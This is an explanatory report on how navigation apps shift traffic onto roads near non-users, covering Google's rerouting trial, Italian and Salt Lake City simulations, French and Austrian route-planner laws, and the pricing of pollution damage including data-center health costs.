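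Choosing similar road types gives residents some protection, because it makes the app less likely to send highway drivers down a lane like the one in Newtown. However, road type doesn't distinguish a highway past warehouses from one past apartment blocks.

Spreading traffic out can also be worse for noise than for speed. Traffic noise rises with the logarithm of the number of cars, so doubling the traffic adds about 3 decibels on both quiet and busy roads. Moving 200 cars an hour from a highway that carries 10,000 to a road that carries 1,000 lowers the highway's noise by less than 0.1 decibel but raises the smaller road's by about 0.8 decibel. Few people would notice either change, so a trial this small probably did little harm through noise. A permanent version that moved more cars could do more harm.

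Measuring the effects on people living near the roads that received rerouted traffic would have been fairly easy, because the switching schedule was already in place. Sound meters and air sensors along some of those roads would have shown whether treatment days were louder or more polluted than control days. Even without sensors, the researchers could have estimated exposure by multiplying each road's change in traffic by the number of people living near it. Crashes are harder to study because they are rare, and six months of slightly altered traffic would probably reveal only a very large effect.

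Several of the same researchers later used a wider set of measurements in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026), a study of the $9 toll that New York City introduced in January 2025 for cars entering its central business district. They combined Google Maps data with readings from air-quality sensors, and used other large American cities to estimate what would have happened without the toll. Speeds inside the toll zone rose by 11 percent, with little effect on air quality. Speeds outside rose too, and the data were detailed enough to detect changes of less than 1 percent. Untolled trips vastly outnumber tolled ones, so their small gains make up most of the total benefit to drivers. Harms add up in the same way, so a loss too small for any one resident to report can still be large across a city.

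The trial's design could hardly have detected induced driving. Bayen told SFGate that if rerouting works too well, "more people will start driving" and the congestion will return, which is why the researchers "only operated at the margin." A new driving habit would raise traffic on both treatment and control days, so comparing them would miss it. To see the effect, Google would have to leave the new routing on for months, starting at different times in different cities, a design called a staggered rollout.

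SFGate also asked Google whether it had told city authorities or the rerouted drivers about the study, and Google declined to comment. A city that knew the schedule could have detected the effects by running its own traffic counts on the receiving streets and comparing days with and without rerouting. Without the schedule, a resident who noticed more cars every other day would have had little chance of working out why.

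### Florence, Milan and Rome

Google compared two versions of one app, so it could not compare a city where many drivers use navigation apps with a city where none do, which is the comparison Leonia's residents had in mind. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated that comparison in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*.

They doubted that anyone could do it on real roads. They argued that a company's trial would observe only part of the traffic, and that accidents and roadworks would keep changing the conditions. Large trials would also need drivers' explicit consent and coordination across the city. Google's trial partly addresses the problem of changing conditions, since alternating over many days averages out much of the chance variation, but it doesn't address consent.

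The simulations reproduce an hour of morning rush in Florence, Milan and Rome, using a traffic simulator called SUMO and trips estimated from the GPS records of private cars. The researchers got routes from the public interfaces of Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, using three different settings for TomTom. They raised the share of drivers following one service from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and ran each step ten times with different drivers chosen at random. The other drivers take an imperfect version of the fastest route, to imitate people who know the city only roughly.

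The team measured carbon dioxide and route diversity, the number of road segments that at least one car uses. Route diversity rises slightly while few drivers follow a service, then falls once adoption passes a threshold between about 25 and 50 percent. The table gives the results in heavy traffic, with ranges covering the different services.

| City | Fall in route diversity at full adoption | Share of emissions on major roads, from no adoption to full | Emissions as adoption rises |
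|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | 18% to 36% | Lowest at 70–80% adoption, then the benefit shrinks |
| Milan | 4–7% | 10% to 26% | Google Maps and TomTom cut them by 19–22% at full adoption; Bing Maps and Mapbox do best at 60–70% |
| Rome | 10–14% | 26% to 34% | Lowest at 20–70% adoption, depending on the service; four services end up worse than no adoption |

The results are most worrying in Rome, where, past their adoption thresholds, Bing Maps raises emissions by as much as 9.1 percent, Mapbox by 4.6 percent and Google Maps by 2.2 percent compared with a city where nobody follows a service. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the services in Rome send cars to a few main roads that are already busy, while in Florence and Milan they send them to main roads with spare capacity. The reversal is not inevitable, since results for several services in Milan keep improving all the way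 to full adoption.

To find the mechanism, the researchers repeated the exercise on an artificial grid of streets. When all cars traveled between the same two points, routes became less varied but emissions kept falling. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first, emissions stopped falling, because the fastest routes met in the middle and cars delayed each other. TomTom's eco-routing setting, which weighs fuel use against travel time, produced much the same pattern in the three cities. An app that picks a low-emission route for each driver can therefore still leave a city with high emissions if it sends too many drivers along the same route.

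At 20 percent adoption, every service in the study would seem good for the city. The harm would appear later without any change to the software, so a developer that looked only at early users would miss it.

### Main roads or side streets?

Major roads make up only about 6 percent of the three cities' networks, but their share of emissions rises in all three as more drivers follow navigation services. This complicates the claim that navigation apps push traffic into quiet neighborhoods. These results suggest that many side streets get quieter, while people who live beside highways and main roads are worse off. Cornacchia and colleagues note that these neighborhoods are often on the edge of the city, and warn that the effect could widen existing inequalities.

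Other models have produced the opposite result. In *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023) review earlier work in which a larger share of app users eases congestion on major roads but puts more cut-through traffic on secondary ones.

The disagreement probably depends in large part on what drivers do without an app. In the Italian simulations, each such driver multiplies the expected time on every road by a random factor between 1 and 5, then takes the route that looks fastest. A driver who overestimates the delay on a main road will take the back streets, and the app returns that driver to the main road. Many real drivers without an app may instead stay on the big roads they know, in which case an app would introduce them to the back streets. The researchers got consistent results with maximum factors of 3 and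 7, but all three settings assume that people's mistakes are random.

The simulations also leave out the days that angered residents most. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates so that the services would use typical traffic instead of reacting to accidents or roadworks. But Newtown's lane filled up because of an accident on the interstate, and Leonia's mayor complained of days when the bridge jammed. Apps may well concentrate traffic on main roads on an ordinary morning and scatter it through side streets when a main road is jammed. Italian cities also close some areas to most cars, and the services already account for those restrictions.

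Google's trial deliberately moved cars off crowded highways, while in the Italian simulations ordinary routing drew cars onto them, so it isn't safe to assume either pattern will hold in a new city. The two patterns harm different residents, and choosing between them requires estimating the harm per car on each kind of road.

### Salt Lake City and drivers without apps

Google had run its own simulation before the trial. Arora, Cabannes and colleagues, in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, modeled Salt Lake City on a day in December 2020, with between 82,500 and 137,000 trips an hour. In the baseline, cars follow real routes from the location histories of consenting Google users. In the other scenario, randomly chosen cars, equal in number to the real Google Maps navigation requests, take the fastest route according to current traffic. These cars save an average of 6.5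 percent of their travel time and 1.7 percent of their emissions. Among those whose route changes, the savings are 12.5 and 3.4 percent.

All of these savings go to the drivers who follow the app. The simulation also includes "background vehicles", which keep their original routes while the others change theirs. Some of these vehicles must have met more traffic and others less. Arora and colleagues do not report their travel times, although the simulation would have produced them. This omission is the easiest to fix in any of these studies because it requires no new data.

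According to the paper, savings should grow as traffic recovers from the pandemic. That may not happen, because in the simulations of Italian cities the benefits were least reliable when roads were crowded and most drivers followed the app.

*Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support* (Storch, Schröder and Timme, 2021) focuses on drivers without apps. In its model, 1,000 commuters choose every day between a road that slows down as it fills and a longer one that always takes the same time. In the main case, 700 share an app that pools their travel times, and the other 300 learn only from their own trips. If commuters respond strongly to differences in travel time, the app's users learn faster, fill the quicker road and push the others onto the longer one. When there are few app users compared with the road's capacity, they save time and everyone else loses time.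 When there are too many, they crowd onto the quicker road together, abandon it together and may end up worse off than people without the app.

Average travel time never improves in this model, however many people use the app. That finding has limited generality because the roads and the number of commuters stay the same every day. The app therefore has no accidents or closures to warn drivers about, and such warnings are a large part of what real apps offer. The model more convincingly demonstrates that app users can displace other drivers even if nobody intends it.

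Toso and colleagues add limits on how many cars a road can hold. When many drivers have an app and nearly all obey it, they may overload one of two routes while the other still has space. Some cars then cannot enter and have to queue at the start, even though the two roads together could carry everyone. A developer that measured only completed trips might overlook much of this delay.

### What simulation can establish before release

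A simulation can run the old and the new version of an app on exactly the same trips, which is impossible on real roads. It can also test levels of adoption that do not exist yet, and it puts nobody at risk. Simulations are therefore good for finding ways an update could hurt people, and for disproving the claim that what helps each user must help the city.

Simulations provide much weaker evidence about the size of the harm in a particular place. In the Salt Lake City model, the typical error in traffic counts at the afternoon peak was 35 percent of the average count, and the error in trip times was 25 percent. Some of this error cancels out when researchers compare two runs of the same model, so a citywide difference of a few percent can still be meaningful. On a side street with little traffic, an error of that size could easily hide a doubling of traffic.

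More measures do not always add information. Cornacchia and colleagues report only carbon dioxide because, in their simulations, it is almost perfectly correlated with noise, nitrogen oxides and fine particles. But a model of traffic and exhaust does not include where people live, so two roads with the same emissions count the same even if one runs past a hospital.

A developer could avoid some of these limits by running the simulation under several assumptions about drivers without the app, on both congested and ordinary days, and reporting the results separately for app users, other drivers and each road. If traffic increases on a group of streets under every assumption, the developer has good reason to change the update or to put sensors there before a switchback test. If the result depends on a single assumption, the developer should check how people actually drive.

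Outsiders can do part of this work without the developer's help, as the Italian study did through public interfaces, but their access is limited. Cornacchia and colleagues had to leave out Waze, which residents in several towns blamed for their traffic, because it offered no such interface at the time. The services' terms of use also prevented the researchers from publishing the routes they had collected.

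## French and Austrian laws on what route planners may recommend

Residents can complain about a navigation app or try to mislead it, but a legislature can order its developer to change the routes, as France and Austria have done. Since 2022, France has required route planners to try to keep mass traffic off roads that local authorities classify as secondary. This duty applies even to roads that remain open to everyone, but it seems to carry no penalty. Since April 2026, Austria has been able to fine a planner that omits official driving bans, but this protects only roads that an authority has restricted and entered in a public database.

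### France's duty to try

France's climate law of August 22, 2021, added article L. 1115-8-1 to the transport code. According to the government's reply to a written question in the Assemblée nationale, *Circulation routière sur les territoires et assistants de navigation*, the article requires digital travel services to show the restrictions in low-emission zones, rank their suggested routes by environmental impact and take account of every restriction on heavy trucks. They must not encourage the mass use of secondary roads to relieve roads built for heavy traffic.

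A decree of August 3, 2022, weakened that last rule. It lets a road's traffic authority classify the road as secondary if it is unsuited to heavy through traffic. The classification must fit the area's mobility plan, if there is one. Services must then "endeavor" (*s'efforcent*) to offer a route that avoids mass use of such roads. The wording quoted in parliament does not specify how many cars count as "mass" use, and each service has data only on its own users. If five apps each sent 100 cars an hour down the same lane, each operator could consider its own share modest.

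The duty lapses during closures, accidents, roadworks, and temporary traffic measures on the main network, and when weather affects its road surface or visibility. Ordinary rush-hour jams are not an exception, so a secondary road should keep its protection during them. But a French version of Hall Lane in Newtown would have lost it on the day an accident jammed the interstate. The exceptions are reasonable because cars have to go somewhere when a main road closes, but they remove the protection on many of the days when residents need it most.

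The decree also requires services to display the greenhouse gases and air pollutants each suggested route would emit, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Decree No 2022-1119 relating to digital travel assistance services* (2022). These figures help drivers who want to pollute less, but they don't protect the people who breathe the exhaust, because a short cut past a school can emit less than a longer trip by highway.

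### The complaint that little had changed

In January 2023 the deputy Thibault Bazin told the government that many mayors were struggling with trucks passing through their communes. He said that to correct a route, mayors had to contact the makers of digital maps through a complicated procedure that might not work. His question, the Assemblée nationale's *Procédure pour modifier les itinéraires des assistants de navigation (GPS)*, asked for a single office to handle such requests. In May another deputy, Dominique Potier, complained that route planners still picked the shortest or fastest route, past schools and clinics and along narrow streets, and asked how the government would enforce the decree.

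The reply to Potier, published on October 3, 2023, dealt mostly with databases. Secondary roads were to be recorded in BD TOPO, a national map database run by the state mapping institute, which was planning an online service for local authorities to edit it. Truck restrictions were to be recorded in another database, DiaLog. The duty to include truck rules had begun in March, but DiaLog was still in development seven months later. A service can't reliably avoid secondary roads without data on which roads are secondary, so the state may have been responsible for part of the failure that Potier described.

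DiaLog was also supposed to show authorities which restrictions the services had included. Authorities could then report omissions, after a waiting period that the ministry had yet to define. The government mentioned no fine for ignoring a secondary road, and no navigation company appears to have been penalized. For now, compliance seems to depend on the services' goodwill.

### Tyrol's bans on detour traffic

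Since 2019, Tyrol, an Austrian state on the main road route across the Alps between Germany and Italy, has banned drivers from using local roads to avoid motorway jams. According to the South Tyrolean news site stol.it, the bans in the winter of 2025–26 applied from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekends and holidays, on selected roads in districts such as Kufstein, Reutte, Imst and Schwaz. Bridge work on the Brenner motorway led to further bans around Innsbruck and in the Wipp valley. The bans cover cars and motorcycles as well as trucks, but exempt residents and anyone whose trip starts or ends in the area, according to an earlier stol.it report.

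Leonia's street closures failed because the borough never got its state's approval, whereas in Tyrol the state supports the bans. Tyrol had about 40 bans by April 2026, according to Daniel Schmid, a Tyrolean member of Austria's upper house, speaking in the debate recorded in the Austrian Parliament's *Beschluss des Nationalrates vom 25. März 2026 betreffend ein Bundesgesetz* (2026).

Apps could still direct drivers onto roads they were not allowed to use. Tyrol's parliament had asked for a law against this in 2018, before the first bans.

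### What the Austrian amendment requires

The law that Tyrol wanted was part of an amendment to the IVS-Gesetz, Austria's act on intelligent transport systems. A committee approved the government's text unchanged on March 19, 2026, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und Mobilität* (2026). The National Council, the lower house, passed it unanimously on March 25, and the upper house raised no objection on April 10.

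Most of the act concerns data. An authority that issues a traffic rule publishes it through the National Access Point, an online directory of transport data. Under section 10(2), navigation services must then include certain published data in their products. The bill's explanatory notes, the Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, list traffic circulation plans, traffic rules, restrictions and temporary traffic measures, if they are machine-readable. A ministry draft from September 2025, the Austrian Parliament's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das IVS-Gesetz geändert wird*, required services to include the data without delay.

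Schmid and the transport minister, Peter Hanke, described this duty differently. Schmid wanted forbidden roads removed from the suggested routes, while Hanke spoke of services having to display official closures. An app that shows a warning but still recommends the road would meet only Hanke's description. The explanatory notes use the verb "integrate", which could cover both descriptions.

The district authority can fine violators up to €6,000 under a clause in force since April 24, 2026, according to JUSLINE's *§ 17 IVS-G Strafbestimmung* (2026), an entry in an online legal database. The previous maximum was €4,000, as JUSLINE's *§ 10 IVS-G Strafbestimmung* (2013) shows, and the government raised it to account for inflation. Margreth Falkner, a Tyrolean member of the National Council, called the penalties considerable, but they are tiny for a company the size of Google. The clause leaves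 open whether each missing ban counts as a separate breach. Even if it does, an app that left out all 40 of Tyrol's bans would risk a fine of at most €240,000.

AustriaTech, a state-owned company, checks compliance. According to its *Informationen zur IVS-Stelle und der IVS-Richtlinie*, it collects declarations of compliance from data suppliers and service providers, checks a sample and asks for evidence. For bans, a better test would be to request routes past each closed exit on a Saturday morning and see what the apps suggest.

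The duty comes from a 2022 EU regulation that applies directly in every member state, so Austria mainly added a visible national rule and a fine. A French town that bans through traffic and publishes the ban in the same form should therefore have a similar claim on the apps. France's weaker duty matters most for roads open to everyone.

### What 1.1 million turned-back vehicles prove

Falkner told the National Council that officials had turned back 1.1 million vehicles in a little over a year, including 175,000 in the Reutte district. The debate appears in the Austrian Parliament's *Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und Mobilität über die Regierungsvorlage (410 d.B.)* (2026).

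Tyrol's figure is good evidence that a great many drivers with no local business tried to use the closed roads. Leonia's traffic counts never established that much. The figure also shows that the roadside checks stopped large numbers of people, regardless of the route their phones had suggested.

The total does not show how many of those drivers were following an app. Some will have known the way, and others may have seen the ban and tried anyway. Andreas Haitzer, another member of the National Council, recalled that drivers had ignored exit bans during tunnel repairs on the Tauern motorway, causing jams on the parallel roads. The total may also count a vehicle more than once if its driver tried several exits.

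Falkner's claim that all these vehicles would have driven through the villages without the checks is probably too simple, because a village road fills up quickly, and once it is as slow as the motorway, drivers and apps have less reason to choose it. But the count also leaves out everyone who stayed on the motorway because of the ban and anyone who got past the checks, so the true effect could be larger or smaller than 1.1 million.

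Tyrol could use the new law to find out what the apps contribute. It could compare the number of vehicles turned back at the same exits before and after an app added the bans, over periods with the same hours of checks and similar motorway traffic. Officers could also ask a sample of drivers which app they were using. If the number turned back fell mainly among users of apps that had added the bans, the change to those apps would be the likely cause. A fall in the total alone could be due to fewer checks.

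### Connecticut's shorter bill

HB 5071, the bill that followed the trouble on Hall Lane, would have prohibited navigation companies from proposing routes that move "heavy motor vehicle traffic" from commuter routes onto local roads. The phrase could mean heavy trucks or a large number of cars. The bill's sponsor, state representative Mitch Bolinsky, described both problems to Communications of the ACM, citing roads too weak for heavy vehicles and the danger from a sudden increase in traffic.

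The passage the magazine quoted lists no roads. Bolinsky thought it unreasonable for 169 municipalities to send their preferences to every app. Bolinsky wanted the state transportation department, which already had its own diversion plan, to act as go-between. Jane Macfarlane, who studies traffic at Berkeley, said the idea sounded good but would be hard to carry out because routing algorithms have to work very fast while people are driving. Her colleague Ismaeel Babur added that an app would need to know why someone was on a street, for example, to deliver food or go home.

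Speed is a weak objection to a fixed list, since an app can mark the roads in advance. A trip's purpose is harder to account for, but Tyrol's exemptions depend mainly on where the trip starts and ends, and the app already has that information. The bill was still in committee when the magazine described it, and it does not appear to have become law.

### A penalty or a closed road

A developer can make an optimizer account for non-users in two main ways. One is to add a penalty to every route that uses a sensitive road, so that the software chooses the road only when it saves enough time. The other is to remove the road from the map for drivers who have no business there. France's duty to try works like a penalty whose size each service chooses. Austria's duty would remove the road for those drivers, if it means what Schmid hopes.

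Suppose one app routes everyone in the invented two-road town and adds a penalty for each car on the side street. A penalty of 16 minutes, equal to the harm to residents, gives the best result, with 200 cars on the street. A penalty of 4 minutes puts 350 cars there. That is fewer than the 400 the app would send with no penalty, but more than the 300 that would use the street if drivers chose their own routes. A developer who set the 4-minute penalty could still truthfully claim to have tried to protect the street.

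The result of closing the street is certain, but in that town closure is better than free choice only when each car does more than 20 minutes of harm. A ban therefore suits places and hours where one more car does a lot of harm. Tyrol's weekend and holiday bans come closer to this than Leonia's ban, which applies for nine hours every day.

| | France: secondary roads | Austria: published bans |
|---|---|---|
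| What the service must do | Try to avoid mass use | Build the ban into its product |
| Who chooses the roads | The local traffic authority | The authority that issues the ban |
| Drivers who know the way | May still use the road | May not, unless exempt |
| Accident on the main road | Duty lapses | Duty continues while the ban applies |
| Maximum fine for the service | None mentioned by the government | €6,000 |

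Both laws leave it to public authorities to detect the harm. Operators know where their services send cars, but neither law requires them to look for streets that are filling up or to warn the town. Residents have to notice the problem and persuade an authority to act. In France the authority then only has to classify the road, but in Austria it has to restrict the road for drivers too, and someone has to stand at the exit to enforce the restriction.

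Maintaining the list also takes work. The Austrian Parliament's impact assessment, *Vorblatt* (2025), predicts little extra public cost because the country already spends €1.6 million a year running a digital map of its road network. Even so, the association of Austrian municipalities wanted to limit the work. In *Novelle zum IVS-Gesetz* (Österreichischer Gemeindebund, 2025), it welcomed the government's plan to use an EU option that, in the cities covered, requires data only for streets with more than 7,000 vehicles a day. This saves effort but excludes the quiet streets where a few hundred extra cars matter most. The association also objected that fines on public bodies would only move money within public budgets, but the final penalty clause does not exempt those bodies.

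The Austrian duty does not protect unlisted roads, and a ban on one road can push more traffic onto them. When an app can no longer recommend a shortcut, it recommends the next fastest route, which may use a smaller, unrestricted road. Schmid described a similar diversion that happened without a ban. When the main road near Obsteig closed completely, navigation devices sent traffic through a hamlet on a municipal road, parts of which were too narrow for two vehicles to pass. Residents could not get in or out. The new law would help there only if an authority restricted the small road and published the measure quickly enough. France's rule would not have helped, because a closure suspends it.

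The act requires authorities to check any reported error in their data and correct it promptly. This helps when a ban is missing from the database, but not when a narrow lane has no ban, because then the data contains no error. Traffic circulation plans may help in that case, since they can show which roads an authority prefers without closing the others. Road authorities want something like this, according to an Intertraffic interview about a workshop with them, where their requests shared the theme that services should consider the impact on society when giving directions.

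### What drivers, hauliers and neighbors object to

Drivers lose the time that a detour would have saved. Falkner admitted that everyone leaves a jammed motorway when the app offers a way around. Supporters of the law replied with concerns about safety. After an accident in the Tyrolean village of Ellbögen, the roads were so full that an ambulance could not get through and a helicopter had to come. Karl Weber, a member of the upper house, asked what would happen in fog. If a queue can block an ambulance, one more car can do far more harm than its noise and fumes do. But Ellbögen is a single case, and nobody in either debate gave figures for delayed ambulances or for the time drivers lost.

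Dominik Oberhofer, the tourism spokesman of the liberal NEOS party, argued that the amendment would also benefit drivers. Tourists get angry when an app sends them to an exit where a police officer turns them back or fines them. This is a strong argument for putting existing bans into apps, but not for the bans themselves.

The far-right FPÖ voted for the amendment but worried about surveillance, cyberattacks and bureaucracy. The surveillance worry has little to do with the bans, since an app can read a list of closed roads without learning anything new about its users. According to the explanatory notes, the only personal data the new national rules affect are the email addresses that data suppliers must provide. The worry about cyberattacks is more reasonable, because if someone tampered with the official data, a false closure would reach every compliant app at once.

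Alexander Öhler, speaking for hauliers in neighboring South Tyrol, called it a disgrace to make transport policy with traffic tickets and said businesses suffered most. Tyrol's government called the local bans self-defense, needed to keep roads safe and traffic moving. Öhler also complained of unequal treatment under a separate holiday ban, which he said stopped South Tyrolean trucks on their way home while Tyrolean firms could keep driving. The detour bans as written make no such distinction, but local firms gain more from the exemptions because more of their trips start or end in the villages.

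Other regions have mostly wanted bans of their own. In August 2025 the Bavarian district of Rosenheim became the first in Germany to adopt them, at ten motorway exits, and other districts followed. The warning in Leonia that closures help less as other towns copy them applies less to an Alpine motorway, because long-distance traffic can stay on it. But the queues there may then grow and reach into the next region. Daniel Alfreider, South Tyrol's minister for mobility, complained that Tyrol could impose such bans while South Tyrol could not. He thought this showed that the Brenner route had separate local measures but no European policy for the whole corridor.

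## Pricing pollution damage, from the social cost of carbon to the Memphis data centers

The French and Austrian laws don't require anyone to estimate how much harm one more car does on a protected road, but economists have made that kind of estimate for air pollution for decades. They can estimate the dollar value of the harm from one more ton of a pollutant released in a given place, and researchers have recently applied their methods to the power plants and generators that supply data centers. The results suggest that this pollution already causes several hundred deaths a year in the United States, many of them far from any data center. The methods are less reliable for the harm that a single plant does to its neighbors, which is the central issue in a dispute near Memphis, Tennessee, over the gas turbines that power the AI company xAI's data centers.

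### From a ton of pollution to a sum of money

The estimate begins with the tons of each pollutant that a source releases. A model of wind and chemistry then predicts how much pollution reaches each county. PM2.5, which consists of particles less than 2.5 micrometers across, does the most damage to health. Power plants release some of it directly, but much of it forms in the air from sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, sometimes hundreds of miles from the source. Population figures show how many people breathe it, and long-running health studies show how much it raises their risk of death.

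Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, gives the usual formula:

extra deaths = population × usual death rate × (1 − e^(−β × rise in PM2.5))

Here β measures how sharply the death rate rises with pollution. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a study of data centers first released as *The Unpaid Toll*, uses a low value of 0.0064 and a high value of 0.0113. Both come from COBRA, a screening model that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) provides. Suppose a power plant raises PM2.5 by 0.05 micrograms per cubic meter in a county of a million adults, 10,000 of whom die in an ordinary year. The formula gives between three and six extra deaths a year, which doctors could not distinguish from the other 10,000.

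Economists convert the deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from surveys or from the extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Muller uses $10 million, EPA's former preferred value adjusted for inflation. At that value, the deaths in the example cost roughly $30 million to $60 million a year.

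Many people object to putting a price on life. One worry is that poor people can afford to pay less to avoid a risk, so a method based on what each person would pay would put a lower price on pollution damage in poor neighborhoods. US agencies avoid this by using the same value for everyone, regardless of income. The broader objection is harder to answer, but regulators still have to weigh lives against money even if they leave out the dollar value. A regulator that rejects a $50 million filter expected to prevent one death has decided that preventing it was not worth $50 million, even if nobody wrote the figure down. Publishing the number of deaths alongside the dollar value at least lets readers who reject the conversion ignore it.

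### Damage compared with what an industry adds

Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, applied this method to every American industry. They ran their model with the country's 2002 emissions, then added one ton of a pollutant at one source and ran it again. The change in national damage is the marginal damage of a ton released there. They repeated this for six pollutants at 10,000 sources. To get each industry's total, which they call gross external damage, they multiplied its tons of each pollutant at each source by the marginal damage there and added up the results.

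They compared the total with the industry's value added, which is the value of what it produces minus what it pays for materials and services from others. The table shows some of the results, excluding carbon dioxide.

| Industry | Damage per year ($ billion, 2000 prices) | Damage divided by value added |
|---|---|---|
| Solid waste combustion | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Sewage treatment | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Coal-fired power | 53.4 | 2.2 |
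| Livestock | 14.8 | 0.56 |
| Crops | 15.3 | 0.34 |
| Trucking | 9.2 | 0.10 |

Damage from all industries came to $184 billion, and coal plants caused more than a quarter of it. Deaths made up 94 percent of the coal damage.

A ratio above 1 does not mean that the country should close the industry. Muller and colleagues say coal plants polluted so much because the rules were too lax. At most plants, a ton of sulfur dioxide did more damage than it would have cost to avoid, judging by the market price of a permit. Tightening the limit until the damage per ton equaled the cost of avoiding it would have cut the damage by more than 80 percent and raised costs slightly. Sewage plants have a high ratio partly because their fees may be lower than what clean water is worth.

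The damage estimate depends heavily on how the researchers value a life. Their main case used $6 million for an average worker and less for older people, who lose fewer years. Coal's ratio was 0.8 with a value of $2 million and 3.6 with $10 million. Counting every death at $6 million, regardless of age, raised the ratio to 5.6, because most people who die from air pollution are old. The ranking of industries hardly changed in any of these tests. The method is therefore better at finding the worst polluters than at setting an exact tax, the remedy Pigou favored.

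### The social cost of carbon

A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, and the damage continues for centuries. The social cost of carbon is its marginal damage, the value today of all future harm from emitting one more ton. Economists estimate how much the ton adds to warming, what the warming does to things such as health and crops, and what those effects cost. They then discount the costs, giving less weight to a dollar of damage the later it occurs. At a discount rate r, damage D occurring t years from now counts today as D/(1 + r)^t.

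EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) set the central estimate at $190 per metric ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, using a discount rate of 2 percent. In the table below, the middle column is a simple illustration with a constant discount rate, and the last column comes from Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*.

| Discount rate | Value today of $1,000 of damage in 100 years | EPA's social cost of a ton emitted in 2020 |
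|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $226 | $340 |
| 2% | $138 | $190 |
| 2.5% | $85 | $120 |

Lowering the discount rate by one percentage point nearly triples the estimated social cost of carbon. At 7 percent, $1,000 of damage a century away counts for about $1 today, so it is effectively ignored. The usual argument for discounting is that people in the future will probably be richer and that money invested now will grow. But the people who will bear most of the damage are too young to object or not yet born, and their descendants' wealth can only be forecast.

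Estimates also depend on whose harm they include. During President Trump's first term, the government used between $1 and $7 a ton, with discount rates of 3 to 7 percent, according to Global ELR's *EPA releases updated elevated estimates for the social cost of greenhouse gases* (2024). Common Dreams' *Is the life of a poor person worth less* explains that officials had left out damage in other countries and given less weight to future generations. In 2021, the Biden administration resumed counting worldwide damage and used $51 a ton, at a 3 percent rate. EPA later raised the figure to $190 because of newer research as well as a lower discount rate. The estimate still omits many kinds of climate damage, according to an agency presentation, EPA (2024).

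### The values US agencies have dropped

The federal government has since abandoned much of this work. In January 2025, President Trump's executive order *Unleashing American Energy* disbanded the working group behind the $51 estimate and withdrew its guidance. EPA's 2023 report is now in an online archive that the agency no longer updates. In February 2026, EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and ended its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It ended its standards for power plants in September, as Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* describes.

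EPA has also stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing PM2.5 and ozone. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) dates the change to January 12, 2026, when the agency released its analysis of a new rule for gas turbines, the kind of machine that powers xAI's data center near Memphis. The analysis covered only the costs and savings of complying with the rule, according to the law firm Taft's *EPA Tightens NOx Standards for New Stationary Combustion Turbines*. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* quotes and disputes the agency's argument that its earlier estimates had given the public a "false sense of precision".

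EPA is right that the figures are uncertain, since coal's ratio could be anywhere from 0.8 to 5.6. But EPA could show that uncertainty by giving a range, and leaving the figure blank has the same effect on the sum as entering zero. In the two-road example, even a rough estimate of the harm was much better than none. The courts may not force EPA to change course. Jeff Holmstead, who led EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, told NPR that the agency must consider both costs and benefits but that no enforceable rule specifies how, according to his law firm, Bracewell (2026).

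Economists outside government still make these estimates. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, calculates that the completed and proposed rollbacks will cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. It values the health benefits lost through the power plant repeal alone at more than twice what EPA expects the repeal to save.

### The Unpaid Toll

Han and colleagues applied the method to American data centers. They counted pollution from the power plants that supply the centers and from the on-site backup generators, most of which burn diesel. They left out pollution from the factories that make the chips.

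For the power plants, they divided the country into 14 grid regions, calculated the share of each region's electricity that data centers use, and assigned data centers the same share of emissions from every power plant in the region. For the generators, they assumed emissions were 10 percent of what permits allow, because records from Virginia and Washington State show actual levels of about 3 to 12 percent. They then used COBRA to estimate the resulting illnesses, deaths and health costs in dollars. The ranges for deaths and health costs reflect COBRA's low and high estimates.

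| | 2023 | 2028, slow growth | 2028, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used (terawatt-hours) | 176 | 325 | 580 |
| Deaths | 433 (320–546) | 705 (529–880) | 1,262 (947–1,576) |
| Health cost ($ billion) | 6.7 (5.0–8.3) | 11.7 (8.9–14.4) | 20.9 (16.0–25.9) |
| Cost per household | $47 | $79 | $142 |

Power plants account for more than 90 percent of the cost. The total for 2023 is 1.3 percent of the health cost of all fuel burned in American power plants, factories and buildings, so data centers are a minor cause of the country's air pollution.

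The harm is spread unevenly across the country. In the worst-affected county, the cost per household is about seven times the national average and 200 times that of the least affected. Several counties in West Virginia rank near the top, partly because coal plants there supply data centers in neighboring Virginia. Pollution from backup generators also crosses state lines. Virginia's generators cost households in Montgomery County, Maryland, $47 a year each, compared with about $30 in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers. A developer that consulted only the county where it planned to build would miss many of the people its pollution reaches.

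COBRA works with whole counties, so it treats a family beside a generator the same as one 20 miles away in the same county. Its background emissions reflect rules in force in May 2018, before the recent repeals. The generator estimate depends on the power staying on. If Virginia's generators ran up to their permitted limits during a long blackout, their health cost would rise from about $260 million to $2.6 billion a year. Han and colleagues ask readers not to use their results for or against any particular project.

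### What one more data center adds

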